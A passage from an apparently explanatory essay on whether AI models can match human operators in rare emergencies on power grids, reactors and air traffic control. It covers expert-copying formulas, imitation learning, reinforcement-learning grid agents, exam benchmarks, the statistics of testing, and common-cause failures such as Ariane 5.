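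All the failed runs failed on the same measure, the share of procedural decisions that were wrong, which ranged from 0 to 100% in both accidents. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring program. They may be right, but if so, the framework cannot yet measure the thing that most resembles an error rate. The choice of roles is also doubtful. The framework gives the lowest-ranking role at Three Mile Island to George Kunder, who in the presidential commission's account was a superintendent who arrived during the first hour. It leaves out the two operators who were at the panel and the supervisor from the next shift who suspected the valve.

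The moderator's corrections are more informative than the pass rates. Without them, the language models behaved more sensibly than the people they were playing. The models' training text very probably included accounts of both accidents, which may partly explain this. Either way, a simulated crew that the moderator has to stop from solving the problem is a poor guide to how often real crews would solve it.

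*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in planning tasks, this time between simulated and real people. An AI agent drew up plans such as delivery routes, while an "operator" held facts that the agent lacked, for example that one driver had to be back by ten. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, and a language model with ordinary instructions played it in others. When the agent proposed a plan that would not work, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. The language model left it out in 7%. When the researchers adjusted the simulated operator to fit the human sessions, its figure rose to 48% and the overall distance from the human replies roughly halved. So calibration helps, but it needs records of real people in the situation being simulated, and there are very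 few for a grid collapse or a reactor accident.

Some simulations are checked even less. In *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations*, Chen, Karaduman and Kuang (2025) had language models play households that manage a battery through price changes and blackouts. The models performed worse as the task got harder, which Chen and colleagues regard as believably human. But they compared the results with mathematical strategies, not with real households.

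Older kinds of model take their limits from psychology rather than from text. In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested one on a game about a flooding subway. Each round showed the water level at two stations, and the player had 20 seconds to estimate the hidden level on the track between them and decide whether to let a train through. Players lost 10 points for stopping a train and 50 for trapping one, which also ended the episode. The model stored each experience as a situation, a decision and a result. In a new situation, it retrieved past experiences, giving more weight to those that were similar, recent or frequent, and chose the option with the better average result.

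The 51 players, all members of the public, made the same decision as the model 39% of the time in the first of ten episodes, and agreement later peaked at 63%. In the seventh episode at least 44 players trapped a train. In the eighth, agreement fell to 47% because players were now stopping trains that the model would have let through. Agreement was back at 59% by the end. Lou and colleagues conclude that the shock of failure made people too cautious, while the accidents only added a few more memories to the model.

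That is plausible for the eighth episode. But the players had already begun to overestimate the water in the seventh. A trapped train ended the episode, so they made those estimates before the accidents that supposedly frightened them. They may have been reacting to earlier failures. The players also chose the mathematically better option only 49% of the time, even at their best. Still, the experiment suggests that a model based on memory alone will mispredict people just after something has gone badly wrong, which is when a prediction would be most useful. How professional dispatchers would react is unknown.

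### Why a copy can beat the original

Unlike these models, a copy of an expert has to make decisions itself, and the earliest successful copies were surprisingly crude. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear model, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to reproduce that psychologist's judgements, without regard to the patients' actual diagnoses.

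On average, the psychologists' judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the truth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The formulas that copied them reached 0.31. The improvement is small but surprising, because the formulas were derived entirely from the psychologists' own judgements.

The explanation is that people are inconsistent. They get tired, or the last case colours the next one, so they judge the same facts differently on different days. A formula keeps the judge's usual policy and drops the variation. If *R* is the correlation between the formula's output and the judge's actual ratings, then

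judge's accuracy = *R* × formula's accuracy + whatever the judge adds that the formula misses

With *R* at 0.8 and a formula accuracy of 0.31, the judge's accuracy is only 0.25 unless the last term adds to it. That term would reflect any special insight, such as noticing that two scores mean something different in combination. In Goldberg's data it was usually too small to compensate for the judge's inconsistency.

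Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found the same thing in a university admissions committee. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he reported that the committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the students. A formula that copied the committee reached 0.25. When he gave every variable the same weight, the correlation rose to 0.48. The committee evidently knew which variables mattered and whether more of each was good or bad, but weighted them poorly.

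This partly supports premise 1. Stress probably makes people less consistent, and a copy fitted to their calm decisions would apply the same policy in an emergency. But clinicians and admissions committees work with weak evidence and slow feedback, which make skill hard to develop. An operator handling a familiar fault has much better cues and may have much less inconsistency to remove. Copying experts also limits how accurate a model can be. A formula that Goldberg fitted to the patients' true diagnoses reached 0.46, well above any average copy, because it did not reproduce the psychologists' mistakes.

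### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review did much to establish that formulas outperform professionals, also gave the best-known reason for sometimes overruling them. In his example, an equation uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentioned that he had just broken his leg, nobody would stick with the equation. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data, so the formula doesn't account for them, but a person sees at once that he won't go.

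Control rooms have plenty of potential broken-leg cases. For example, a maintenance crew may have left a valve shut, or a power station may ring to say that it cannot hold its output. Such facts may arrive by telephone and never enter the model's data. An experienced operator who hears one can immediately abandon the usual response.

Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1989 and concluded that professionals who are free to overrule a formula do so too often, and are usually less accurate than if they had followed it. The broken-leg objection therefore justifies an override only when the new fact is unmistakable and clearly matters, not whenever an expert feels that a case is special. Lou and colleagues suggest running their memory model alongside a dispatcher and issuing an alert when the two diverge, but the alert would not distinguish a dispatcher who was overreacting to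 a recent accident from one who had just heard that a pump had failed.

A linear formula cannot use a fact it has no variable for, but a language model can take a broken leg into account if someone mentions it. The planning tasks in Tang and colleagues' study test this directly, because the hidden facts were ones such as a truck that broke down that morning or a certificate that had lapsed while the records still listed it. Given all the facts at the outset, four recent models produced unworkable plans on 5 to 28% of the tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, their first plans were unworkable on 58 to 98%.

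The models were also poor at working out what to ask. Many of the important facts were paired with decoys that sounded just as important but made no difference to the best plan. Before submitting a first plan, the models uncovered 39 to 52% of the important facts and 32 to 41% of the decoys, apart from one model that asked almost nothing. They recovered a good deal after someone rejected the first plan, but this is less reassuring on a grid, where the first sign of a bad plan may be a line tripping.

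### What experts cannot say

If the missing facts and rules are in people's heads, one could try to collect them all beforehand. Klein and his colleagues turned their interviews with fire commanders into a general technique, the critical decision method. The expert first describes a difficult incident. For each decision, the interviewer then asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next, and what a novice would have got wrong. Experts recall details when discussing a particular incident that they would leave out when answering a general question, such as "how do you decide when to pull a crew out?"

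In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers tried to turn this kind of knowledge into expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. One of the best known, Stanford University's MYCIN, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blind test on ten cases of meningitis, a panel of specialists found 65% of its recommendations acceptable. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty prescribed for the same cases, and their individual acceptance rates ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN is one of the clearest cases of a program capturing expertise, but no hospital adopted it for routine use, and it could not detect when a patient's problem lay outside its rules.

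Extracting the rules was slow and difficult. Much of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, gave the example of recognising a face among thousands without being able to explain how. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied physics laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone, and that every group that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

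Experts can also give wrong reasons for their decisions. The fire officer who got his crew out of the burning house attributed this to a sixth sense, which an engineer could not have programmed. Interviews seem to work best for finding out which cues an expert noticed and what they expected to happen, and less well for finding out how they combined these. They cannot recover a judgement about an emergency that nobody has been through.

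### Learning from what experts do

In imitation learning, developers record what an expert saw and did at each moment, then train a network to produce the same action from the same observations. The expert doesn't have to give reasons, so tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle. It shows up in the actions even if the expert can't explain it. A language model trained on operators' logs and phone calls would work in much the same way.

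The records are still incomplete, because a log of switching actions leaves out what the operator noticed and decided to leave alone. A network may also learn to rely on the wrong cue. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrated this problem with a car that has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on this driver's behaviour can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but it will then fail to brake for a pedestrian. Control-room records contain many similar traces, such as an acknowledged alarm or a call to a neighbouring grid, which result from the operator's decision but which a network can learn to use as if they were its cause.

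A subtler problem is that small errors compound. The copy learns from situations the expert encountered, and a good expert avoids trouble. After one mistake, the copy may face a situation the expert never did, and make another mistake because it has no example of how to recover. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University had this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a van by watching a person drive. Because the driver stayed in the middle of the lane, the network had no examples of what to do near the edge, and Dean Pomerleau had to generate artificial images of the road as seen from a van that had drifted.

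Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the worst case for this problem in 2010. Suppose a copy makes *T* decisions in a row and errs with probability ε in situations typical of the expert. Each bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. If errors did not affect later steps, the expected loss would be at most *T*ε. But if one error can put the copy permanently off course, an error on the first step can spoil all *T* steps, one on the second can spoil *T* − 1, and so on. The worst-case total therefore grows with the square of the number of decisions, and the bound is usually written as *T*²ε.

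With ε at 0.001 and 50 decisions, the copy makes at most 0.05 bad decisions on average if errors don't compound, and at most 2.5 if they do. It has roughly a 5% chance of erring at least once in the 50 decisions, and in the worst case every decision after the first error is also bad.

The bound describes the worst case, and many systems recover from errors more easily. If a grid operator connects one reactor too many on a quiet afternoon, the voltage dips a little and there is time to disconnect it. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that a suitable training objective can also avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions. But an emergency is close to the worst case, because one wrong step can remove the chance to correct it.

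In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The builders train a copy on the expert's records and let it act. When it gets into situations the expert would have avoided, they ask the expert what to do in each one, add the answers to the data and train a new copy. They then repeat the process. If the copy's typical mistakes are recoverable, it learns to recover from them after enough rounds, and its expected total error grows roughly in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

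Each step of this is hard for emergencies on critical infrastructure. Operators can't let a half-trained copy push a real grid towards collapse to see what situations it gets into, so the exercise has to happen in a simulator. The expert then has to say what to do in thousands of paused situations. Experts who judge by recognition rely partly on how a situation developed and what they expected to happen next, and a snapshot leaves out most of that. In the strangest situations, the expert's answer may be no better than the copy's. But the expert can answer calmly and with time to think, so a copy trained this way might do better in familiar kinds of emergency than the same expert would under pressure.

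Even a perfect version of DAgger deals only with situations that the copy's own actions create, and conditions can also change for other reasons. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model was built on and those in which it is used. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, so few voltage-controlling units were scheduled that a copy of Spain's operators would have been outside the range of situations it was built on before it made any mistake. The situation was unfamiliar to the operators too, but they could telephone a power station and ask what it was doing.

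### Which parts of judgement have been captured

Models have captured the repeated part of expert judgement fairly well: which cues matter, what each one indicates, and how an expert usually responds. With enough similar cases, a model can apply this knowledge more consistently than the expert it copies, and it does not tire. MYCIN suggests that even quite specialised reasoning can be written into a program if the problem is narrow and someone patiently extracts the rules.

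Nobody has demonstrated the same for the judgement that operators need when an emergency departs from the pattern, such as noticing the fact that makes the usual response wrong, giving up a diagnosis that no longer fits, or recovering from a situation that no expert would have got into. Models that copy experts fail here mainly because they lack examples to learn from. Experts do not reliably succeed either, as Three Mile Island showed, so even a faithful copy might not be worth having. The case for premise 1 in a rare emergency therefore depends on a system that can match operators by learning the task itself, without relying on what experts have done before.

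## Systems that learn the operator's task directly

A task model does not have to make decisions the way an operator would. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became stronger than the best human players. If a program could learn to run a grid in the same way, it would not matter much that experts struggle to put their knowledge into words. The shortage of records from rare emergencies would also matter less, because a simulator can produce as many emergencies as training requires.

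However, the rules of chess are an exact simulator of chess, while nobody has an exact simulator of a national grid, a reactor accident or busy airspace. The evidence for task models comes almost entirely from simulators and written exams, so its value depends on how much those leave out.

### Trial and error on a simulated grid

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program that learns, usually called an agent, repeats a short cycle, which in grid research often represents five minutes of operation:

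1. The agent receives the state of the grid, such as the load on each line, the voltages and the demand.
2. It chooses one action from a permitted list, which may include doing nothing.
3. The simulator applies the action and calculates the new power flows.
4. The simulator returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well.

Over many cycles, the agent adjusts its choices to increase the total reward it can expect:

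*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the next one, and so on. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, which is more than eight hours later, still counts for about 37% of an immediate one. This lets an agent learn to accept a small loss of reward now to avoid a collapse in the evening.

Most of this research is about switching. Power spreads over every available path between power stations and customers, so opening a line, or changing how lines connect inside a substation, pushes power onto other paths. Switching is cheaper than changing the output of power stations, but people have difficulty searching through the possible arrangements because their number grows very rapidly with the size of the grid.

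*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that an untrained agent cannot practise on the physical network because it would cause many blackouts. Even in a simulator, if every breach of a safety limit simply counts as failure, the agent gets no information about how close it was to an acceptable action. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore gave their agent a separate safety cost, based on the share of lines over their capacity and the share of points on the grid with voltage out of range. A language model also reviewed the agent's stored experience and suggested better actions where the agent had chosen badly. The simulator checked each suggestion before it entered the training data.

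On simulated grids with 36 and 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), this agent kept the grid running longer and incurred lower penalties for safety breaches than the methods it was compared with. Because penalties only discourage breaches, engineers need a separate check to rule breaches out by blocking dangerous actions before they reach the equipment. That check also relies on a model of the grid.

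### From competitions to tree search

RTE, the French transmission company, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to interest outside researchers in the problem. The first ran for six weeks in 2019 and used a small grid with 20 lines and 5 generators. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), entrants' agents had to operate the grid for several simulated days, and the organisers ranked them on ten secret scenarios. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes how the winning team first trained its agent to imitate good decisions and then improved it by reinforcement learning.

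The 2020 competitions used larger grids, including one with 59 lines and 22 generators. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that teams from Baidu and Huawei, two technology companies with little experience of power systems, finished ahead of State Grid of China on both tracks of the later 2020 competition. This supports the idea that a good task model need not start from an operator's expertise. Agents also did better after training against an opponent program that attacked the grid.

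The competitions ran until 2023, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. More recently, *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapted AlphaZero's method to the first competition's small grid of 14 substations. It used 1,004 scenarios, with about a tenth kept for testing. Each scenario covered 28 days in 8,064 five-minute steps. The disturbances were changes in demand and generation that could overload lines and set off cascading failures. The paper describes no opponent like the one in 2020.

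Their agent did nothing until a line reached 98% of its capacity. It then searched a tree of possible futures, trying an action in the simulator, following the consequences, trying another action, and so on, up to 250 times. At each branch it picked the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average reward the search has found after action *a*, and *P*(*a*) is a trained network's estimate of how promising that action is. *N* counts all visits to that point in the tree, *n*(*a*) counts the visits that tried this action, and *c* is a constant. The second part of the sum is large for actions the search has hardly tried, so the search keeps exploring instead of settling on the first action that works. After the search, the agent favoured the action that led to the longest survival.

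| Method | Average steps survived, out of 8,064 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO), changing generation | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO, switching, with training in stages | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| Heavily tuned PPO with added rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| Tree search, simple survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

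Doing nothing kept the grid running for only about three days, so the problem was not trivial. Another standard learning method, DQN, did much worse than doing nothing and survived only 1.1% of the time. The best agent received a reward of 1 for each step the grid was still running and 0 for a collapse or an illegal action. With a more elaborate reward, which combined overloads, costs and other aims, the agent survived an average of only 4,484 steps. Zetto and colleagues think that penalties for minor overloads discouraged the agent from trying unusual switching that would have saved the grid.

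Zetto and colleagues compared the agent only with other programs, so the 98.4% score shows that tree search beat earlier software, but not whether it would outperform human operators. The score is the average share of the 28 days that the grid survived, measured at the best point in training and averaged over four training runs. If the scenarios that failed did so about halfway through, roughly 3% of all scenarios ended in a collapse.

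When Zetto and colleagues removed the trained network's guidance from the search, the agent still survived 7,220 steps on average, almost the same as the 7,250 with guidance. Most of its skill therefore seems to have come from looking ahead in an accurate simulator. The experiment used the same software as both the simulator and the grid, which made the task much easier than it would be on a real grid.

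The most stable version of the agent received only the loads on the lines. Adding voltages and other measurements slowed its learning and did not improve its score. Using only line loads suits the problem the simulator produces, which is overloaded lines. Zetto and colleagues cite the Iberian blackout as an example of the danger they want to prevent, but that was a voltage problem, and the final collapse took less than half a minute. An agent that checked line loads every five minutes would have had little chance of detecting it.

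A method that searches 203 switching actions on a 14-bus grid may also need a different design on a national one. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026), which tests AI agents on studies for connecting new equipment, takes 10,000 buses as typical of a large transmission operator and notes that earlier published work on such agents reached only about 100 to 200. Zetto and colleagues suggest dividing the grid among several agents.

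### Language models as operators

Unlike an agent trained on line loads, a language model can, at least in principle, use information from a power station's phone call. Researchers have therefore begun to test language models on operators' work.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters that runs on a single workstation, on an exam that American reactor operators had to pass until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission discontinued it in 2022. Each exam had 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as reactor physics and thermodynamics, and the pass mark was 80% with no rounding up. The study used the 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021.

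Without extra training, the model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. Hwang and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on specialised material, using 3,577 other questions from the regulator's question banks and step-by-step explanations written by a stronger model. They also added retrieval, in which a program looked up relevant passages in government handbooks and gave them to the model before each question. With fine-tuning and retrieval, the model passed 8 of the 14 papers and answered 79.8% of all the questions correctly. A candidate whose true level is almost exactly at the pass mark will pass roughly half the time, largely by luck. Hwang and colleagues accept that nobody would call a human with this record reliably qualified.

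Before fine-tuning, the model scored 48% on the 2015 exam paper for boiling water reactors, close to its average for that type of reactor. The best fine-tuned version scored 68%, about 11 points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues infer that the training questions covered some of that paper's subjects poorly. They warn that a fine-tuned assistant would give no sign of such a gap in use.

Hwang and colleagues excluded frontier models, the most capable AI systems, because plant owners often cannot send their data to an outside company. Those models would probably have done better, since GPT-4 passed medical and legal licensing exams several years ago. But even a perfect score would not qualify a model to run a reactor, because the exam papers contain nothing on emergency procedures, and human candidates must also pass a written exam on their own plant and a practical operating test.

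*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) tested something closer to an emergency decision. In dangerous fire weather, American utilities sometimes shut off power lines that could start a wildfire. The operator may then open a few more lines so that the remaining ones do not overload and fewer customers lose power. Chehade and Zhu built 200 such scenarios on a simulated grid with 118 buses and 186 lines, and allowed up to three more lines to be opened in each.

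They began with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and trained it to imitate the answers of an exact optimisation program that used simplified equations ignoring voltage. They then sampled pairs of the model's own plans, checked them with the full equations, and trained the model to prefer the plan with the smaller voltage deviations. The full calculation failed to find a workable operating state for half of the plans before training and for fewer than one in ten afterwards.

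A much simpler neural network, with a single hidden layer and the same training examples, had the lowest failure rate. However, its costs varied more and some of its decisions were expensive, and the language model kept voltages closer to normal in the scenarios where every trained method worked. The language model was competitive, but its general knowledge did not make it the most reliable. Its main potential advantage is that it could take account of an unusual fact described in plain words, but this experiment did not test this because the model received only standardised summaries of the grid. Chehade and Zhu do not propose letting it control anything directly. Software checks that each plan uses only available lines and stays within the limit of three, and takes no action if no plan passes.

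### AI agents on an air traffic controllers' course

In air traffic control, researchers have put AI agents through part of the training that human controllers receive. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by NATS, the main British air traffic service, with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project team adapted NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees. Agents can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty before taking three hidden exercises of half an hour each. An instructor watches each hidden exercise and writes a report on it. A certified assessor then uses the reports to decide whether the agent is satisfactory in each area.

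Using human instructors makes this a better test than a survival score. Controllers have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. NATS also teaches them to give instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. An agent that relies on a last-minute correction might finish an exercise without breaching the minimum distances, but an instructor would still mark it down.

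One of the two agents, Hawk, follows rules that its builders drew from interviews with experts and discussions with instructors. The other, Falcon, plans a route and heights for each aircraft, then repeatedly revises the plans until they are safe and efficient. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of Hawk in January and August 2025. In January, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas that the instructors assessed: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. By August it was satisfactory in three, which is quick progress, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

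The agents also skipped communication and what NATS calls human factors, two areas in which human trainees must perform satisfactorily. Communication was left out because the agents send instructions through software and do not talk to pilots. Human factors include how trainees recover from their own mistakes. The course is only the first stage of a controller's training, and it uses a fictional piece of airspace. According to Carvell and colleagues, no system in operation anywhere makes controllers' decisions for them.

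Pepper and colleagues also built a simulator of the real airspace over London from records of more than 20 million flights. It varies how fast aircraft climb and how long pilots take to respond, and it hides the true wind from the agent, so the agent cannot simply memorise how flights behave. But they leave radio failures and aircraft straying into controlled airspace to future work, although a controller's judgement would matter most in these emergencies.

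### Limiting what a model may do

Even an AI system that performs well shares the grid with many other participants, and they all affect one another. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, uses a mathematical game to study these interactions. The players, which the paper calls operators, are companies that generate electricity and companies that buy it for groups of customers, not control-room staff. Each player tries to increase its own payoff, and a mismatch between supply and demand brings a heavy penalty.

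In the version of the game that caused trouble, players with AI could choose any possible level of generation or demand, while players without it could choose only levels close to their current one. The game includes no actual AI system. In each round, one player updates its choice, picking option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)), where *u*(*a*) is the payoff and *T* sets how strongly the player favours the best option. The player is therefore more likely to pick a good option, but can always pick a bad one.

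Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each number of AI players. With one or three on each side, total welfare improved steadily. With six or more, an increasing number of runs fell into a much worse state, from which they rarely recovered. According to the working paper, a player with every option open can occasionally make a huge mistake that the others may be unable to compensate for, while a player restricted to small changes can make only small mistakes. RAND's popular account instead attributes the problem to players without AI failing to make sense of the others' moves. Performance did not fall when AI meant faster decisions, more reliable communications or choosing the best option more often.

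This is weak evidence about real grids. The game gives AI players more options but no more skill in choosing among them, and a real company would presumably want both. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their version cannot represent cascading failures. The mechanism is still believable, and it is a reason to limit how far an automated system can move a grid in one step.

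An agent that can only choose from 203 switching actions cannot do anything else, even something useful like calling a power station to find out what has gone wrong. General-purpose agents need tighter limits because they can take actions that nobody listed in advance. Instructing such an agent to stay within a task is a weak safeguard, since it works only if the agent interprets the instruction correctly and follows it. Anyone who gives a general-purpose agent control over equipment should enforce its permissions in separate systems that the agent cannot change.

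### How many emergencies would be enough

Suppose a model handles every test emergency correctly. How confident should a regulator be? If the true chance of failure in each emergency is *p*, and the emergencies are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

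(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Supporting a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies therefore requires an *n* of about 3,000, with no failures. A single failure raises the required *n* to about 4,700. A perfect score on the hundred or so test scenarios in the tree-search study would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%. Three flawless air traffic exercises would be compatible with a rate as high as 63% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers).

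Real emergencies are too rare to provide enough evidence. A grid with one serious emergency a year would take 3,000 years to record enough of them. A hundred similar grids could pool their records and finish in 30 years, but by then both the grids and the model would have changed. Any substantial update to the model weakens the earlier evidence, because the regulator would be approving a slightly different system from the one in the record.

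Simulators can easily run enough tests. The London airspace simulator runs up to 200 times faster than real time, so 3,000 half-hour exercises could take under eight hours. But the formula requires the tests to resemble a random draw from the emergencies the model will face. Three thousand versions of the same line fault might provide little more evidence than one. If developers look at the failures, fix the model and run the same scenarios again, a perfect score no longer supports the same conclusion.

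The kinds of emergency that nobody put in the simulator are a bigger problem. Let *q* be their share of real emergencies and *f* the model's failure rate in them. The overall failure rate is

(1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *f*

If 5% of real emergencies are of a kind missing from the simulator and the model fails in half of those, the second term alone is 2.5%. That is 25 times the target of 1 in 1,000, and further testing in the same simulator won't reveal it. Engineers can't measure *q* in the simulator, but they can reduce it by studying accidents and near misses. For example, the case missing from the Three Mile Island crew's simulator had already occurred at Davis-Besse.

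Nobody has proved that human crews meet this standard either, and the 14 crews in the Norwegian simulator study were far too few to show it. Human operators do have decades of service on real systems, where they have faced surprises that no simulator contained. That record is good evidence about ordinary faults but much weaker evidence about any particular rare emergency. It would be unfair to require a model to handle 3,000 emergencies perfectly while accepting a crew on the basis of a licence and a few simulator sessions.

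To justify replacement, the model only has to be at least as safe as the people it replaces, and comparing the two directly on difficult scenarios can take far fewer tests. If crews failed in 20% of the scenarios and the model in 5%, about 75 runs by each would usually be enough to show a difference. The result would apply only to the kinds of emergency in the simulator, but the same kinds would be missing for both the crews and the model. Zetto and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, and Chehade and Zhu had no human operators in their tests. Carvell and colleagues came closest, because their instructors scored a mix of recordings of humans and agents, but they did this to check whether the instructors' scores agreed with one another, and the humans were still in training.

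## Backup machines and the failures they share

Even a model that does very well in tests will sometimes fail in use. Premise 3 is that backup automated systems can cover those failures as well as people cover one another's. Engineers have used backup machines for decades, and they protect very well against broken parts but much less well against design mistakes.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

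Redundancy comes in several forms. A standby unit takes over when the main one fails, like the diesel generator in a hospital basement. Parallel units work together, but each can carry the load alone, like the engines of an airliner. In a voting system, three or more units each calculate an answer, and the system acts on the majority answer. The units can be identical, or engineers can build them to different designs, hoping they will have different weaknesses. John Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), a study of how engineers and regulators think about redundancy, traces voting systems to the mathematician John von Neumann. While trying to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes in the 1950s, he realised that a system could be more reliable than its parts.

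Let *p* be the chance that one unit fails during some period. If two units fail independently, meaning that one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail, the chance that both fail is *p*². With *p* at 0.0001, that is 0.00000001, or one in 100 million. A two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two units fail, which has a chance of 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 0.00000003. This is about three times the chance for the pair, but the pair's figure assumes that the failed unit can be identified, which voting doesn't require.

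Regulators like this calculation because it gives them figures that nobody could obtain by testing. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of 0.0001, and about 300 million to support 0.00000001. If two units each fail at the first rate and are independent, multiplying their rates gives the second. Downer notes that American aviation rules allow each safety-critical element of an airliner no more than one failure in a billion hours, and that redundancy makes it plausible to claim such a rate.

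A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly separate backups together. Suppose that one tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that also disables the other unit. The chance of losing both is then

0.1 × *p* + (0.9 × *p*)² = 0.00001 + 0.0000000081 ≈ 0.00001

which is a thousand times worse than the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a third or fourth unit exposed to the same cause would make almost no difference.

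The shared cause can be environmental. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The engines restarted once the aircraft had sunk below the cloud. Airlines had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Maintenance can also be the shared cause. Downer describes an airliner whose three engines all leaked oil because the same people had serviced them and left out the same seals. The power stations in the Iberian blackout were in a sense backups for one another, but they disconnected in quick succession because they were all responding to the same rising voltage.

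### Ariane 5

Software can also cause a machine and its backup to fail together. On 4 June 1996, the European Space Agency's Ariane 5 rocket swerved, broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 37 seconds into the launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup alongside the other, ready to take over immediately.

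The software came from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Running it in flight had let Ariane 4's engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989, but it had no purpose on Ariane 5. One of the routine's results depended on horizontal speed, and the software converted that result into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed.

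Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They believed the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But nobody seems to have checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

The specification also required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. That is sensible when a random fault has damaged one unit's hardware, because the other unit can take over. Here both units were running the same program on the same flight, so both hit the same error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later. The rocket's main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles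 as far as they would go.

The hardware in both units was working when they shut themselves down. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of planning only for random hardware failures, and argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until they have shown it is correct. The accident was also a case of distribution shift, even though the software had not been trained on data.

### One flight plan stops two systems

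British air traffic control had a similar failure 27 years later. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a NATS computer system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The system was meant to identify the part of each route that crossed UK airspace and send it to controllers. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next.

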